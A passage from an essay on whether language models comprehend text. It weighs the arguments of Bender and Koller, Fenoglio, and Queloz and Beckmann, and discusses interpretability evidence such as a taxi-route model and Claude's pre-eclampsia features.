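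In their best-known example, two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the messages and eventually takes over one side of the conversation. It manages small talk. Then a bear approaches the person at the other end, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has nothing useful to say because it doesn't know what sticks or bears are.

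A modern chatbot could give sensible advice about the bear, because its training data contains a great deal about both bears and sticks. To maintain their argument, Bender and Koller have to say that even good advice doesn't show understanding. But then bad advice doesn't show a lack of it either, because their verdict depends on how the system learned and not on what it answers. They can call a sailor's misreading of the harbour log an ordinary slip by someone who understands English, while giving a model no credit for reading the log correctly. They have a consistent reason for judging the two differently, but they can't use misreadings as evidence that a model doesn't comprehend.

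The argument also applies only to systems trained purely to predict text. Developers now also train many chatbots on images and on people's judgements of their answers. It is a separate question whether this training provides the missing link to meaning.

Grzankowski and colleagues argue that learning to predict words doesn't rule out learning anything more. To complete the sentence "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a model has to solve a small problem in logic. Training on many such sentences might or might not teach it to reason, and we can't tell which from the training method alone. Bender and Koller could reply that logic is a matter of form. That would protect their claim about meaning, but a model could still draw the right conclusion about Tomas.

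### Can a model be mistaken at all?

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, goes further and calls "hallucination" a misnomer. A person who asserts something commits to it, so others can challenge the claim, ask for reasons and hold the person responsible if it is false. Fenoglio argues that a model makes no such commitment, so its output may be wrong but the mistake is not the model's. The people who read the output decide whether it is correct and bear the consequences of relying on it.

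Under this theory, a clerk who misreads the log has made a mistake but still participates in human language. A model does not, however well it reads, though this is easier to forget when the model is more capable. Fenoglio says explicitly that no behaviour could satisfy the criterion, because it concerns a system's place in a social practice. Neither a misreading nor a perfect reading is therefore evidence, under the theory, of whether a model comprehends.

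This is a reasonable account of responsibility, since a lawyer who files an invented case can't pass the blame to ChatGPT. But it leaves out a lot about the errors themselves. It doesn't explain why one model guesses far more often than another, or why the same model reads a short text better than a long one, because those differences come from the models and the texts rather than from readers' expectations.

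Fenoglio also says that better training alone can't eliminate hallucinations. That is true if "hallucination" means any output without a commitment behind it, since a model's true statements lack one too. But this doesn't rule out training that removes false statements, which is what most users want.

In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) reply to those who want to drop talk of understanding altogether. A doctor who gets an unusual diagnosis from a model must decide whether to trust it. Learning that the diagnosis came from pattern-matching doesn't help, because good and bad answers both come from pattern-matching. The doctor needs to know whether the patterns reflect the causes of the disease or just the way people write about it. According to Queloz and Beckmann, anyone who draws that distinction has brought back the concept of understanding under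 another name. Fenoglio could accept the distinction but call it reliability, and then part of the dispute would be about which word to use.

### Comprehension by degrees

Queloz and Beckmann propose that a model understands what it is doing when its answer comes from sound internal machinery, meaning machinery that reflects how the relevant things in the world depend on one another. On their view, understanding varies in depth, which is how accurate and general the machinery is, and in hold, which is how reliably the machinery is used correctly and controls the answer.

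A model can therefore fail even though it contains the machinery it needs. That machinery may stay inactive, receive a garbled version of the problem, or be overridden by a cruder process. The model may also have too little room to reason. In one experiment that Queloz and Beckmann describe, models almost always failed to balance brackets, and strengthening the reliable parts of their machinery raised accuracy to nearly 100%. The theory applies to people as well as models. The student who overlooks Moses understands deeply enough but has a weak hold on that understanding on that occasion, and the same may be true of a model that blames Tomas.

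They interpret GPT-4o's failed rhyme in this way too. The model could explain the rhyme scheme and recognise the error, so they think it had some understanding, but that this understanding didn't control what it wrote. They acknowledge that answers alone can't show whether the model lacked the ability to rhyme or had it but something else overrode it.

Evidence from inside a model can sometimes distinguish these cases. Vafa and colleagues trained a small model to predict a Manhattan taxi's next turn. Almost all its turns were legal, but some implied impossible streets, and it did much worse when forced to make detours. They concluded that the model had not learned the real street map. Beckmann, Queloz and a colleague later found an accurate map in the model's internal activity. On difficult trips, the model represented the taxi's position on that map too weakly and lost track of the taxi.

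The taxi model had learned its map from sequences of directions, so training on symbols alone can produce an accurate model of a situation. Bender and Koller could still object that a street map is not a speaker's intention. A sceptic might also object that a good map is little use if the taxi gets lost. That is true for a passenger, but the map matters a great deal to a developer, who has to improve how the model uses it rather than teach the model the streets.

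Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a description of a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and other symptoms, and asked what else to check for. The model suggested disturbed vision. The description didn't name a disease, but features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, became active inside the model and led to the answer. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits a different diagnosis. The model had used an unstated fact to connect the stated ones, as people do when they build a situation model.

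A correct answer doesn't guarantee such a process. Queloz and Beckmann also describe a small model that reliably sorted film reviews into positive and negative, but did so partly by the actors' names. Changing a name often reversed the model's classification, even though the review's opinion was the same.

The evidence for internal situation models is still narrow. The taxi model is tiny, and the medical example is a single answer from a small 2024 model. *When Context Misleads* adds that models carry internal information about whether a text is coherent, but that information may not affect the answer. For *The Salt Ledger*, good evidence of comprehension would be that the model internally represents Tomas as being at sea, and that suppressing this representation changes its answer from Ines to Tomas.
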